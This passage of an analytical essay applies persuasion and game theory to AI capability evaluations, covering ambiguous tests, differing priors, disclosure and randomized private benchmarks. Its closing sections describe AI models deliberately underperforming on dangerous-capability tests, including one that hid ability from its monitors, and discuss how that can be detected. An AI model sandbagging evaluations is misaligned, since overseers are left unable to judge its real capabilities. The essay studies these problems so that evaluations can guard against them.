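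The developer leaves open which of the two tests an outside laboratory will run. An evaluator that applies maxmin plans for the worst case, which is the less accurate test, and its best plan under that test is to follow the recommendations. The developer then expects 8.4 or 8.8, depending on which test is run. If it also applied maxmin, it would count only the 8.4 and gain nothing. With an α of one half, it values the arrangement at 8.6, and Cheng calls the extra 0.2 an ambiguity premium. Cheng proves that every sender with α below 1 can get such a premium if and only if some change to the best open test would benefit the sender without hurting the receiver, provided that the receiver's responses stay the same.

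Cheng and colleagues find a similar effect under the smooth ambiguity rule. Their example is a banking regulator that designs a stress test for investors. When banks are healthy, both sides want the same investment. When banks are weak, investors who are sure of it speculate, which the regulator wants to avoid. The regulator's best open test amounts to running a perfect test with probability 0.75 and otherwise a worthless one that always recommends the same cautious investment. Ambiguity-averse investors give extra weight to the worthless test. At one degree of aversion, the regulator can run the perfect test with probability 0.78, and investors behave as if it were 0.75. The regulator's payoff rises slightly, from 1.25 to 1.28, and the investors gain too.

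Cheng and colleagues prove that the sender never gains from a consistent receiver when the receiver has only two options, such as approval and refusal. The receiver benefits from a more informative test only if it acts on what it learns. With three options, it can benefit from following a recommendation that is good but not the best, whereas with two, any departure from its best response means either ignoring the information or doing the opposite of what it should. The sender therefore has no shared gain to exploit when there are only two options.

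#### What the sender knows, and what nobody knows

In these models, the sender knows no more than the receiver about which test will run, but an AI developer usually knows how its own staff ran an evaluation. Cheng and colleagues show that a sender who knows in advance which test will run gains nothing from ambiguity when the receiver is consistent. The sender can always offer the best open test, so it never accepts less than that test would give. The receiver's plan is a best response to some average of the possible tests, and the sender's payoffs, averaged in the same way, can't exceed what the best open test gives. Every informed sender therefore gets exactly that amount. On this account, a developer gains from vagueness only if the vagueness comes from something it can't foresee, such as the discretion of an outside laboratory.

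Cheng's 2025 paper also allows for several priors, which brings it closer to AI evaluation because evaluators often have no single prior for danger. If both sides use maxmin, the sender still gains nothing when there are two states and two options, as when an evaluator approves or refuses a model that is either above or below the threshold. The general case is open because step 2 of the earlier proof can fail. With several priors, the worst case may combine one test under one prior with a different test under another. The receiver's plan is then a best response to the combination, but it may not be a best response to any single test the sender could have announced. These results assume that both sides share the same set of priors, which a developer and an evaluator may not.

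Whether real evaluators keep to their plans is an empirical question. Cheng cites a 2019 experiment by Denis Shishkin and Pietro Ortoleva that used a test with an unknown code, like the one in the drug example. Most subjects behaved consistently, which counts against the assumption behind Beauchêne and colleagues' result. But people in a laboratory don't face the pressure that an agency does when it has just received an alarming report.

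### What rules about evaluation reports could change

Cheng's main theorem covers both a receiver who updates in a way that keeps its plan and one who commits to the plan in advance. Commitment protects an evaluator from strategic vagueness only if the evaluator chooses the plan as a whole. An evaluator that plans for the worst interpretation of each possible result separately will commit to a rule that contains the doctor's mistake.

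A binding rule can also limit how far a developer can persuade an evaluator with tests whose error rates are known. In the approval example, suppose the evaluator commits to approving a model only if the posterior probability that it is dangerous is at most 0.02. The developer's best test then passes about 5% of dangerous models instead of 26%. The developer's chance of approval falls only from 0.78 to 0.71, while the evaluator's expected payoff rises from 0 to 5.7. The risk is that no available test can meet the threshold. If the best one passes 10% of dangerous models, the posterior after a pass is 0.04, and the rule blocks every harmless model. The evaluator then loses the expected payoff of 4.3 it would have received by approving the models that pass.

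Rules that require developers to disclose their test protocols replace a set of possible tests with a single one. In the approval example, the developer must then go back to an open test, and its chance of approval is at most 0.78. The developer still keeps the advantage of choosing which errors the test makes.

Developers have to disclose more than the final test. The persuasion models assume that the sender reports every result, but a developer could run a test repeatedly and report only a pass. Suppose a dangerous model passes 5% of the time on each independent attempt, and harmless models always pass. After one attempt, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 0.3 to 0.02. If the developer had up to ten attempts, a pass lowers it only to 0.15. An evaluator who doesn't know the number of attempts can't tell which probability in this range applies and, under maxmin, refuses approval.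 A developer that registers its protocol and number of attempts beforehand can win approval for a model that passes on its only attempt, so honest developers would also benefit from a rule requiring registration.

The same reasoning applies to the amount of elicitation and the scoring of runs in which a model cheats. METR published the scoring rule behind each of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, so an evaluator can choose the estimate that fits its concern. It could not do that with a single figure published without a method, however precise the figure looked.

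Requiring the developer to disclose its test doesn't always make the evaluator better off. In the example with three options, the vague arrangement gives the evaluator a payoff of at least 3, and 5.8 if the laboratory runs the perfect test. If the developer has to announce the test, it chooses the less accurate one, and the evaluator gets 3 for certain. An evaluator that could prescribe the perfect test would approve every harmless model, refuse every dangerous one and get 7.

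## When developer and evaluator disagree before the test

In the usual persuasion models, sender and receiver start with the same prior, but a developer and an evaluator often don't. Suppose the evaluator gives a probability of 0.30 that a model is above the capability threshold, and so dangerous, while the developer gives 0.05. The developer may know something the evaluator doesn't, such as the results of unreported tests, in which case sharing it can end the disagreement. Or both may have seen the same evidence and still differ because their priors differ, in which case the developer has no further evidence to share. Economists have worked out what follows in each case, though not for AI, and the AI examples below use invented numbers.

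### Agreeing to disagree

Private information alone cannot sustain an open disagreement between people who trust each other, as Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). His theorem concerns common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal. The proof takes four steps:

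1. Let P be the narrowest fact that is common knowledge between the two.
2. The first person's possible pieces of information divide P into parts. In every part that person's posterior must be the same number, q₁, or q₁ would not be common knowledge.
3. The probability of the event given P is an average over these parts, so it also equals q₁.
4. The same reasoning for the second person gives q₂. Both started from the same prior, so both have calculated the same probability, and q₁ = q₂.

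Aumann illustrates this with a coin. Two people consider every possible bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. If one sees heads and the other tails, the first puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and the second at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how often the other tossed the coin, one exchange may not be enough for them to agree, because three heads in four tosses also lead to 2/3. But if they keep exchanging their revised numbers, they will end up agreeing.

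The same calculation applies to a model. Suppose the developer and the evaluator both start with a probability of 0.20. Each then sees independent evidence, which moves the evaluator to 0.30 and the developer to 0.05. If each trusts the other's number and knows how the other reached it, both should move to about 0.08. But an evaluator has less reason to trust a number from a company that gains from release, so the developer would probably have to show its evidence too.

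The developer and evaluator can know each other's estimates and still disagree. In another of Aumann's examples, recast here, one of four equally likely situations holds, and the model is dangerous in the first and the fourth. The evaluator can tell only whether the situation is one of the first two, and the developer can tell only whether it is the fourth. In the first situation, the evaluator estimates the probability of danger at 1/2 and the developer at 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, but they disagree because the developer isn't sure that the evaluator knows the developer's estimate. Once the developer announces 1/3, an evaluator in the third situation would know the model is safe and drop to 0. When the evaluator repeats 1/2 instead, the developer can rule out the third situation and also moves to 1/2. Repeating an estimate after hearing the other side's can therefore convey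 information.

If two parties keep disagreeing openly, their priors may differ, or one may doubt the other's honesty or reasoning. The game theorist John Harsanyi held that rational people with the same information should have the same probabilities. Aumann acknowledges that people who respect each other often disagree anyway, which might count against Harsanyi's view, but adds that they may suspect each other of systematic biases. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists accept that utilities are personal but rarely accept that probabilities are, when Savage's theory derives both separately for each decision-maker.

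Different priors are plausible for new AI capabilities. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, suggest that open disagreement can come from a lack of experiments or historical records that would bring people's beliefs closer, and nobody has a long record of models near these thresholds. Asking both sides what they believe, and what they believe about each other's beliefs, can't always show whether they disagree because of different priors or private information. As long as both consider the same things possible, a common prior with suitable private information can produce the same answers to any finite number of such questions.

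### What each side expects from the same test

Suppose the developer and evaluator really have different priors, and both know it. They agree to run a test that detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

| | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's probability of danger | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Developer's probability of danger | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

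A positive result raises the developer's estimate only to where the evaluator's began. It also widens the gap between their estimates from 0.25 to 0.48, even though both reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

The evaluator's odds of danger are about eight times the developer's before the test and after either result. Alonso and Câmara prove more generally that if both sides agree on a test's error rates, anyone who knows the two priors and one side's posterior can calculate the other's, whatever the test was. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the claim that anything can happen in economic models without a common prior, and this fixed relation is a good example of a remaining limit.

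A change in the ratio also shows that the two sides disagree about the test as well as the model. Suppose the evaluator suspects poor elicitation and thinks the test detects only 40% of dangerous models. After a negative result, the evaluator puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 0.22, and its odds are about 24 times the developer's.

Before the test, the evaluator expects a positive result with probability 0.31. Its expected posterior is 0.31 × 0.77 + 0.69 × 0.09, which equals its prior of 0.30. The two are always equal, because someone who expects evidence to move their opinion in a particular direction should have moved it already. But the developer gives a positive result a probability of only 0.135, so it expects the evaluator's posterior to average 0.18. A developer that privately puts the probability of danger at 0.60 expects the evaluator's posterior to average 0.44.

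If q is the developer's own probability, the average it expects is

0.30 + 0.48(q − 0.30).

The developer therefore expects the test to move the evaluator 48% of the way towards the developer's opinion. A better test moves the evaluator further.

| Test | Average expected by a developer at 0.05 | Average expected by a developer at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Detects 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 0.18 | 0.44 |
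| Detects 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Perfect | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove the general theorem in *Information Validates the Prior*. Each person expects evidence to move the other's average estimate towards their own prior, but not past it, and more informative evidence to move it further. Both expect the gap between them to shrink, though a particular result can widen it. Here the developer expects the gap to fall from 0.25 to 0.13, and the evaluator expects it to fall to 0.20. The theorem holds whenever there are two states, such as dangerous and safe. With more states, it requires that the two priors differ in a consistent direction and that higher test results always point towards higher states.

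If developers' payoffs fall steadily as the evaluator's probability rises, a developer at 0.05 will welcome the test and one at 0.60 will avoid it. Payoffs could fall this way if the evaluator demands more safeguards the more worried it is. A cut-off for release can reverse these preferences because, as in the release game, a test can only help a developer that would otherwise be refused and can only hurt one that already has permission. If the evaluator allows release only when its probability is 0.10 or below, even the developer at 0.60 wants the test, which gives it a 48% chance of approval. If the cut-off is 0.40, even the developer at 0.05 would rather avoid the test.

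### Designing a test for someone with another prior

A developer that designs the test can also choose which errors the test makes. In the earlier persuasion example, where the evaluator's prior was 0.30 and its cut-off 0.10, the developer's best test passed every harmless model and 26% of dangerous ones. This test is best for the developer whatever the developer's own prior, but how much the developer gains over using a perfect test depends on that prior.

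| Developer's probability of danger | Chance of approval, perfect test | Chance of approval, developer's best test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

A confident developer gives up almost nothing by accepting the perfect test, so if a developer claims to be confident but insists on a lenient test that costs no less, the evaluator has some reason to doubt the claim.

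Alonso and Câmara distinguish two kinds of receiver. A sender regards a receiver as a sceptic if it would do better with a receiver who shared its own opinion, and as a believer otherwise. One might expect a sender to leave a believer uninformed, since the theorem of Kartik and colleagues implies that evidence would usually make matters worse. But Alonso and Câmara prove that if there are at least three states and the receiver acts on an average estimate, the sender can find a helpful test for almost every pair of priors. (The proof also requires the sender's payoff to vary smoothly with the receiver's action.)

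In the original example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The same probabilities can also describe three levels of danger from an AI model whose developer considers it much more dangerous than the evaluator does.

| Danger | Evaluator's prior | Developer's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 (moderate) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 (severe) | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The evaluator's average estimate of danger is 0.30 and the developer's is 0.90. The developer would expect a perfect test to raise the evaluator's estimate to 0.90. But suppose the developer chooses a test that reveals only whether the danger is moderate. The test makes no errors, and the evaluator knows exactly how it works. If the danger is moderate, the evaluator's estimate rises to 0.50. If it isn't, the estimate falls to about 0.17, because the evaluator considers no danger five times as likely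 as severe danger. The developer is 90% sure the danger isn't moderate, so it expects the evaluator's estimate to fall to 0.20 on average.

A test might have this form without anyone intending it. A weak model scores low because it lacks the ability, a moderately capable one scores high, and a very capable one may score low because it hides what it can do. This is a real possibility, since OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing. A low score would then reassure an evaluator who thinks severe danger is unlikely but alarm one who thinks it is likely.

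With only two states, this kind of design can't help, because any result that worries one side more also worries the other more. If the developer's payoff falls in proportion to the probability the evaluator assigns to the worse state, a developer who is less worried than the evaluator does best with a perfect test, and one who is more worried does best with no test.

### More evidence, less disclosure

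Disagreement also affects how hard a developer looks for evidence and how much it reveals. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study an adviser and a decision-maker who would agree on the best decision if they knew the true state of the world, but who have different priors about it. The adviser chooses how much effort to spend on finding evidence, and can hide evidence but not falsify it.

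To apply their model, suppose the developer is the adviser and the evaluator chooses a level of precaution. Both want precaution to match the true danger, and each has a loss equal to the square of any difference between the two. The evaluator's prior estimate of danger is 0 on an arbitrary scale and the developer's is −2, so the developer is less worried. Each prior has a variance of 1, and so does the error in the test result, s. After seeing s, each side averages it with its own prior estimate. The evaluator chooses precaution of s/2, while the developer would prefer s/2 − 1, so the test has reduced their disagreement from 2 to 1.

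If the result is public, the developer's expected gain from it is

(1 − 0.5) + (2² − 1²) = 3.5.

The first part comes from lower uncertainty about the danger, as the variance falls from 1 to 0.5. The second comes from persuasion, since the developer expects the evidence to bring the evaluator closer to the developer's opinion. A developer with the same prior as the evaluator would gain only 0.5, so it would have less reason to pay for a test.

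If the developer can hide the result, it won't always disclose it. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is an even chance that the developer has a result. In equilibrium, the developer hides results between about 0.4 and 4.4. It reveals lower results because they are reassuring, and higher ones because they worry even the developer enough that it wants the evaluator to take strong precautions. The evaluator responds to silence by raising precaution from 0 to about 0.2. Che and Kartik call this the prejudicial effect, and it gives the developer a further reason to find evidence it can show.

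More disagreement therefore leads to more effort but less disclosure. If effort were fixed, the decision-maker would do best with an adviser who shared its opinion. Che and Kartik prove that when the adviser chooses the effort, some difference of opinion is better than none, because a small difference increases effort noticeably while causing very little concealment. By analogy, a regulator that can't monitor an outside tester's effort might prefer a tester whose opinion differs slightly from its own. A rule requiring publication of every result would prevent concealment without removing the motive to persuade.

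Developers and evaluators also want different things. Che and Kartik add this to their model by letting the two sides prefer different decisions in every state. In the example, suppose some developers want precaution to be 1 lower than the evaluator does, however dangerous the model is.

| Developer | Expected gain from a public result |
|---|---|
| Same prior and same preference as the evaluator | 0.5 |
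| Same prior, wants less precaution | 0.5 |
| Less worried, same preference | 3.5 |
| Less worried, wants less precaution | 5.5 |
| More worried (prior estimate of 2), wants less precaution | 1.5 |

A commercial interest in release makes evidence much more attractive to a developer that sincerely believes its model is safe, because the developer expects the evidence to favour release. Without that belief, it has no reason to expect this, and the commercial interest alone doesn't make evidence more attractive. If the evaluator let the developer decide whether to release the model, the developer would no longer need to persuade anyone or avoid suspicion, and would probably test less.

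The assumption that the developer can't falsify evidence is doubtful for capability tests, given what poor elicitation can do to a score.

### What a refusal to test reveals

An evaluator can learn from a developer's refusal to test. In the earlier example, the test detects 80% of dangerous models. If taking it is as unwelcome to the developer as a 0.05 rise in the evaluator's probability of danger, and the evaluator would infer nothing from a refusal, the developer would take the test whenever its own probability of danger was below about 0.20. A developer that claims a probability of 0.05 but refuses is either more worried than it admits or faces drawbacks the evaluator has overlooked, such as delay or the exposure of trade secrets.

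If the developer's worry comes from private information, the evaluator should become more worried too. But if it comes only from a more pessimistic prior, the evaluator learns something about the developer from the refusal, but nothing new about the model.

Kartik and colleagues model refusals that come from private information. An agent knows something about its quality that the market doesn't, and can pay for a public test. The market judges the agent by the result or by the absence of one. Suppose that developers' private probabilities of danger are spread evenly from 0 to 0.6, so the evaluator's initial estimate is 0.30, and that taking any test is as bad for a developer as a 0.20 rise in that estimate. In equilibrium, only developers whose private probability of danger is below some cut-off take the test.

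| Test | Developers that take it | Evaluator's probability after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Detects 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 75% | 0.52 |
| Detects 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 41% | 0.42 |
| Perfect | 33% | 0.40 |

Fewer developers take a test when it is more accurate. The developer at the cut-off is the most worried of those who take the test, so it benefits when the evaluator mistakes it for an average one, and a more accurate test corrects this mistake more often. Refusing a poor test is therefore a worse sign than refusing a good one at the same cost, because almost all developers except the most worried would have taken the poor test.

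Making a good test cheaper, by contrast, raises participation. If the cost of the perfect test falls from 0.20 to 0.05, the share of developers that take it rises from a third to five-sixths, and the evaluator's probability after a refusal rises from 0.40 to 0.55. If the test were free, every developer would take it. A regulator could therefore learn more from refusals by paying for the tests itself. In the approval model of Hossain and colleagues, too, if one company gains from applying, so does every company with a better product. But a drug company that doesn't apply earns nothing, whereas an AI developer that refuses a voluntary test may still be free to release its model, so how much it loses by refusing depends on what the evaluator can do in response.

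The outside tester may have incentives of its own. Kartik and colleagues show that a monopoly tester paid by each customer would choose the least informative test available, since that attracts the most customers. In the extreme case, it sells a worthless certificate that everyone buys because the market would assume the worst about anyone without it. This is one reason to separate testers' income from the developers they assess. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

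### Disagreements that outsiders cannot see

Published evaluations don't reliably show how often developers and evaluators disagree. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually give outside assessors confidential access under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. They add that public information seldom shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. METR reported that OpenAI's review of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation changed none of the conclusions, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI agreed with them.

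To tell whether the two sides disagree because their priors differ, an outsider would need each side's probability before the test, the error rates each side attributes to the test, and each side's probability afterwards. If both sides recorded the first two before seeing the results and the third afterwards, the outsider could check whether the ratio of their odds had stayed the same. If it had changed, the outsider could ask what else they disagreed about, such as the quality of the elicitation or evidence that only one side had seen.

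## Private benchmarks drawn at random

An evaluator that writes its own test can keep the tasks secret and draw them at random. Truong, Wang and colleagues model this choice for AI benchmarks in *Strategic Evaluation*. Their theorems assume that the evaluator wants models to be good at everything society needs and that the developer wants a high score. On a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer may want a low score, and some of the conclusions then reverse.

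The game has three steps:

1. The evaluator announces how it will draw tasks and how it will score a model on them.
2. The developer, knowing both rules, trains a model.
3. The evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score, which is the developer's payoff.

A task can be a single question or a whole benchmark. Each task has a social relevance, μ, which is roughly how often people need it. The evaluator's payoff is the model's average score over all tasks, weighted by μ. Neither side has to know every task. Developers often have private tests that evaluators have never seen, and there may be tasks neither side has thought of.

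### Why a published test leaves gaps

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer's payoff depends only on those tasks, so the developer gains nothing by improving the model on others. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed test that leaves tasks out can guarantee the best result for society. They consider a model that scores below the best on the published test, then add an untested task on which it is far better than any other model. Society would prefer this model, but the developer has no reason to build it.

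This can happen even if no test question leaks into the training data, because a developer can still specialise in the kind of task being tested. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test in which Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Specialisation would explain these drops, though the changes may also have made some tasks harder.

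### What one random task changes

Suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a set unknown to the developer. The developer's expected score is the model's average score on every task the developer thinks could come up, weighted by how likely the developer thinks each one is. The developer therefore trains the model to raise this average, which depends on its own beliefs about the test.

In an example with invented numbers, society needs three skills: coding (50% of needs), medicine (30%) and rare languages (20%). A model's score on each task equals its skill at that task. The squares of the three skills can add up to at most 1, so once a model reaches that limit, improving one skill means reducing another.

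| Test and developer's belief | Coding | Medicine | Languages | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published test, half coding and half medicine | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.566 |
| Random task, developer expects 50/30/20 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.616 |
| Random task, developer expects 60/30/10 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.605 |
| Random task, developer is sure it will be coding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
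| Random task, developer applies maxmin to every possible mix | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.577 |

Even if the evaluator has no language tasks, the developer will train for languages if it thinks the evaluator might have one. An evaluator can therefore encourage work on skills it can't measure, but only if the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. If the developer is sure that only coding will come up, the secret test does worse than the published one.

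The last row goes beyond the paper, which assumes the developer has a single probability for each task. A developer without such probabilities might prepare for the worst case and make all three skills equal. In this example, that is better for society than the published test, but it gives too much weight to rare needs.

### How wrong the developer's belief can be

Truong and colleagues bound society's loss using the total variation distance between the developer's belief and social relevance. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities for each task. If society's needs are 50/30/20 and the developer expects 60/30/10, the differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.1. The distance ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no task in common.

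Let B be the largest gap between any two models' scores on the same task. Then

society's loss ≤ 4B × distance.

The loss is an average of score gaps, none larger than B, so it can never exceed B. The bound of 4B times the distance is informative only when the distance is below one quarter. A more careful version of the same argument replaces 4B with 2B, which makes the bound informative up to a distance of one half.

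Even the tighter bound can be much larger than the actual loss. In the example, B is 1 and the distance is 0.1, so the two bounds are 0.4 and 0.2, while the loss is about 0.012. A small distance guarantees a small loss, but the loss can also be small when the distance is large.

A developer also has to estimate how its model will do on tasks it can't try. Truong and colleagues show that if the developer trains on a random sample of n tasks of its own, the upper bound on its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Secret tests therefore work better when developers have many tests of their own.

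### Noisy scores or leaked tasks

A score based on one task is too noisy for a leaderboard. If the evaluator draws k tasks, the variance of the score is roughly proportional to 1/k. But in the repeated version of the game, the developer sees the tasks after each round and gradually learns what the evaluator tends to test.

Suppose there are N tasks in all, and the developer starts with a belief that matches social relevance exactly. After it has seen m drawn tasks, its belief is a weighted average, with weight m/(m + N) on what it has seen and the rest on its original belief. The bound on society's loss becomes

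4Bm/(m + N).

This reaches B when m is a third of N. The table assumes 1,000 tasks, each of which the model passes half the time.

| Tasks per round | Standard deviation of the score | Rounds for which the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 333 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 33 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 3 |

A weekly leaderboard with ten tasks a round would lose its guarantee in about eight months. If 2B replaced 4B, the guarantee would last about 100 rounds.

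The incentive remains even when the guarantee no longer holds. If the evaluator in the earlier example has only coding and medicine tasks, in equal numbers, a developer that has seen N/3 tasks expects a mix of 50/35/15. The value to society is then 0.613, just below the maximum of 0.616. It falls towards 0.566, the value under the published test, only as the developer becomes certain that the evaluator never tests languages.

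How quickly this happens depends on how firmly the developer holds its original belief. The proof gives that belief the weight of N observations, but the prior stated in the theorem has the weight of only one. With that prior, the first ten tasks would account for ten-elevenths of the developer's updated belief, and the guarantee would no longer hold after one round.

Real tests can leak even if the evaluator never publishes a task. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that leaderboards gradually reveal information about a fixed hidden test by repeatedly reporting scores on it. By 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. An evaluator that tests a model on the developer's servers also has to send its questions there. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that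 contracts and promises not to log the questions may not keep them out of later training data. It proposes running the test in sealed hardware, where the developer can't see the questions and the evaluator can't copy the model.

### Adding the missing tasks

Leaked information does harm because the test is biased. If the evaluator drew tasks exactly in proportion to social relevance, a developer that learned this would train for what society needs. Truong and colleagues therefore let the evaluator correct its test between rounds. The evaluator finds larger gaps in the test more easily, and when it finds one, it moves a share ρ of the test's weight to tasks near the gap. In the example, an evaluator with a 50/50/0 test and a ρ of 0.1 would discover that languages were missing and could change the test to 45/45/10.

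Corrections also make old observations less useful to the developer. The number of observations that still matter levels off at k/ρ, which is 100 when k is ten tasks a round and ρ is 0.1. With corrections and 1,000 tasks in all, the bound never rises above about 0.36B, whereas without corrections it would pass B in the 34th round.

With each round of corrections, the part of the loss caused by the test's original bias is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so at a ρ of 0.1 it halves about every seven rounds. The proof leaves a remainder that disappears only if each correction is spread in proportion to social relevance, so an evaluator that fixes one narrow gap at a time may never reach the ideal test.

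Truong and colleagues also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round. If σ² is the variance of a single task's score and ρN is greater than σ², the formula is

k* = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ).

For 1,000 pass-or-fail tasks with an even chance of passing, the formula gives about five tasks a round when ρ is 0.1 and two when ρ is 0.01. An evaluator that finds gaps faster can reveal more. The formula treats one unit of score variance as being as bad as one unit of lost social value, but a different weighting could be chosen.

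Gaps in a benchmark suite may be easier to find than to fill. According to Truong and colleagues, Stanford's public benchmark suite HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, although researchers produced hundreds every year.

### The MMLU-Pro simulation

To test the theory numerically, Truong and colleagues used the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. They fitted a statistical model that explains the answers by eight underlying skills, then ran the game on a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew only 90 of these, which called on four of the eight skills. Truong and colleagues represented the developer as a list of eight skill levels with a limited total budget, as in the three-skill example, and did not train any AI models.

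Testing on a single random task brought a developer close to the best possible result for society if the developer knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks. The published test fell short no matter how many of the evaluator's tasks it included, because none of those tasks needed the other four skills.

In the repeated game, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds when the evaluator made no corrections, and it grew faster when each round revealed more tasks. With a ρ of 0.1 or 0.2, the loss rose at first and then fell. The total loss ranged from below 0.1 to above 7, depending on ρ and the number of tasks per round. It was highest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely corrected its test. Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks operate this way.

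The formula for k* was only a rough guide. At a ρ of 0.01, it gave about 10 tasks a round, but the total cost was lowest at 3. At a ρ of 0.1, it gave about 12, but the total cost was lowest at 34, although many other values did almost as well. The simulation confirms that the mathematics works as expected, but real developers may not form beliefs or respond to them in the way it assumes.

### Secrecy can reward the wrong skill

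A later simulation by some of the same researchers gives a less favourable picture of private tests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) modelled six AI companies, their customers, funders and a regulator, with language models making many of the decisions. It measured the gap between scores on each benchmark and how well the companies' models served customers who needed the skills the benchmark was meant to test. Making all 13 benchmarks private narrowed this gap on 10 and widened it on 3.

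The gap widened because the hidden tasks measured a slightly different mix of skills from the public ones. For example, a clinical reasoning benchmark depended mainly on medical knowledge, but its hidden version gave more credit to general reasoning, at which the companies' models were already strong. Scores rose while customers were no better off. When the hidden and public tasks measured the same mix, no consistent pattern appeared. Dave and colleagues chose the differences in skill mix themselves and did not test whether real benchmarks have them.

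Outsiders would struggle to notice such a shift because they can't inspect a secret test. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability. Cruz and Aji (2026) argue in *LLM Olympiad* that closed benchmarks only delay some of the problems with public ones.

An evaluator can also weaken the incentive to specialise without hiding the kind of task it uses. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies a leaderboard whose designer fine-tunes every model on the same practice tasks before testing it. Extra preparation by a developer then adds little, because each model is already near its best possible score. In a case study with five sizes of one model family, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking when the designer did no fine-tuning. When the designer fine-tuned every model for 3,000 steps, a developer would have needed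 at least 384,668 extra steps to change the ranking, according to curves fitted to the results.

### When the developer wants a low score

Part of Truong and colleagues' argument also applies to tests on which a high score triggers safeguards, though they do not analyse such tests. Suppose the developer cares only about its score and can lower it only by really removing abilities, for instance by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. Let μ now stand for how much harm each ability could do. The proof still holds if every score is replaced with its negative. The developer then removes only the tested abilities if the test is public, but removes every ability it thinks might be tested if the test is secret and random.

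The argument fails when the developer can lower the score without removing the ability, either by eliciting it poorly or by making the model underperform. The developer can do either without knowing the questions.

Suppose there are 100 hazardous tasks, a model can do 60 of them, and the evaluator tests ten.

| Developer's strategy | Tasks the model can still do | Expected passes, ten known tasks | Expected passes, ten random tasks |
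|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Remove the ability to do ten tasks (the tested ones, if known) | 54 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Make the model underperform in every test | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove all the hazardous abilities | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Drawing tasks at random defeats a developer that removes only the abilities it expects the evaluator to test. It doesn't distinguish removing abilities broadly from underperforming on every task, because both produce the same score. Underperforming is also likely to cost the developer less, especially if customers value the abilities. Uncertainty about the test can therefore give the developer a reason to hide abilities broadly, rather than to improve its model broadly as before.

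A model may underperform even if its developer doesn't want it to. *Propensities Please* (2026) told the model Kimi K2.6 that good answers would be treated as a sign of dangerous ability. The model deliberately did badly on many of the questions, but on none of them without the warning. It only needed to know what kind of test it was taking, not the questions in advance. An evaluator therefore has to hide a test's purpose as well as its content.

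An evaluator could do this by mixing hazardous tasks with similar ones on which the developer wants a high score. Suppose the developer gains 1 point from each pass on an ordinary task and loses 5 from each pass on a hazardous one. If neither the developer nor the model can tell the two kinds of task apart, underperforming benefits the developer only when more than a sixth of the tasks are hazardous. This might work for cyberattacks, which use many ordinary programming skills, but it would be harder for tasks that plainly concern biological weapons.

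Drawing only a few tasks also works less well for finding dangers. Truong and colleagues' evaluator cares about average performance, which a small sample can estimate, but a single dangerous ability may be enough to cross a capability threshold. If 5 tasks out of 1,000 would reveal that ability, a random draw of 10 includes at least one of them about 5% of the time, and a draw of 100 about 41%. An evaluator looking for rare dangers would normally want to run every relevant task it has, even though this exposes more of its tasks.

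Gaps are also harder to correct. Truong and colleagues suggest that evaluators can learn about them from users' complaints. People complain when a model can't do something they need, but someone who finds that a model can help with an attack may not want to report it. The evaluator may learn of the gap only after the harm has occurred.

Some statistical checks can expose deliberate underperformance. As *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains, someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test should do about as well as chance, so a score far below chance shows that they knew the answers and avoided them. On 100 four-option questions, guessing would produce 10 or fewer correct answers less than once in a thousand tests. But when the small models in that study were told to underperform, they tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, which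 this check can miss. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a test based on a series of scores, for an agent that has to stop once its measured danger passes a limit.

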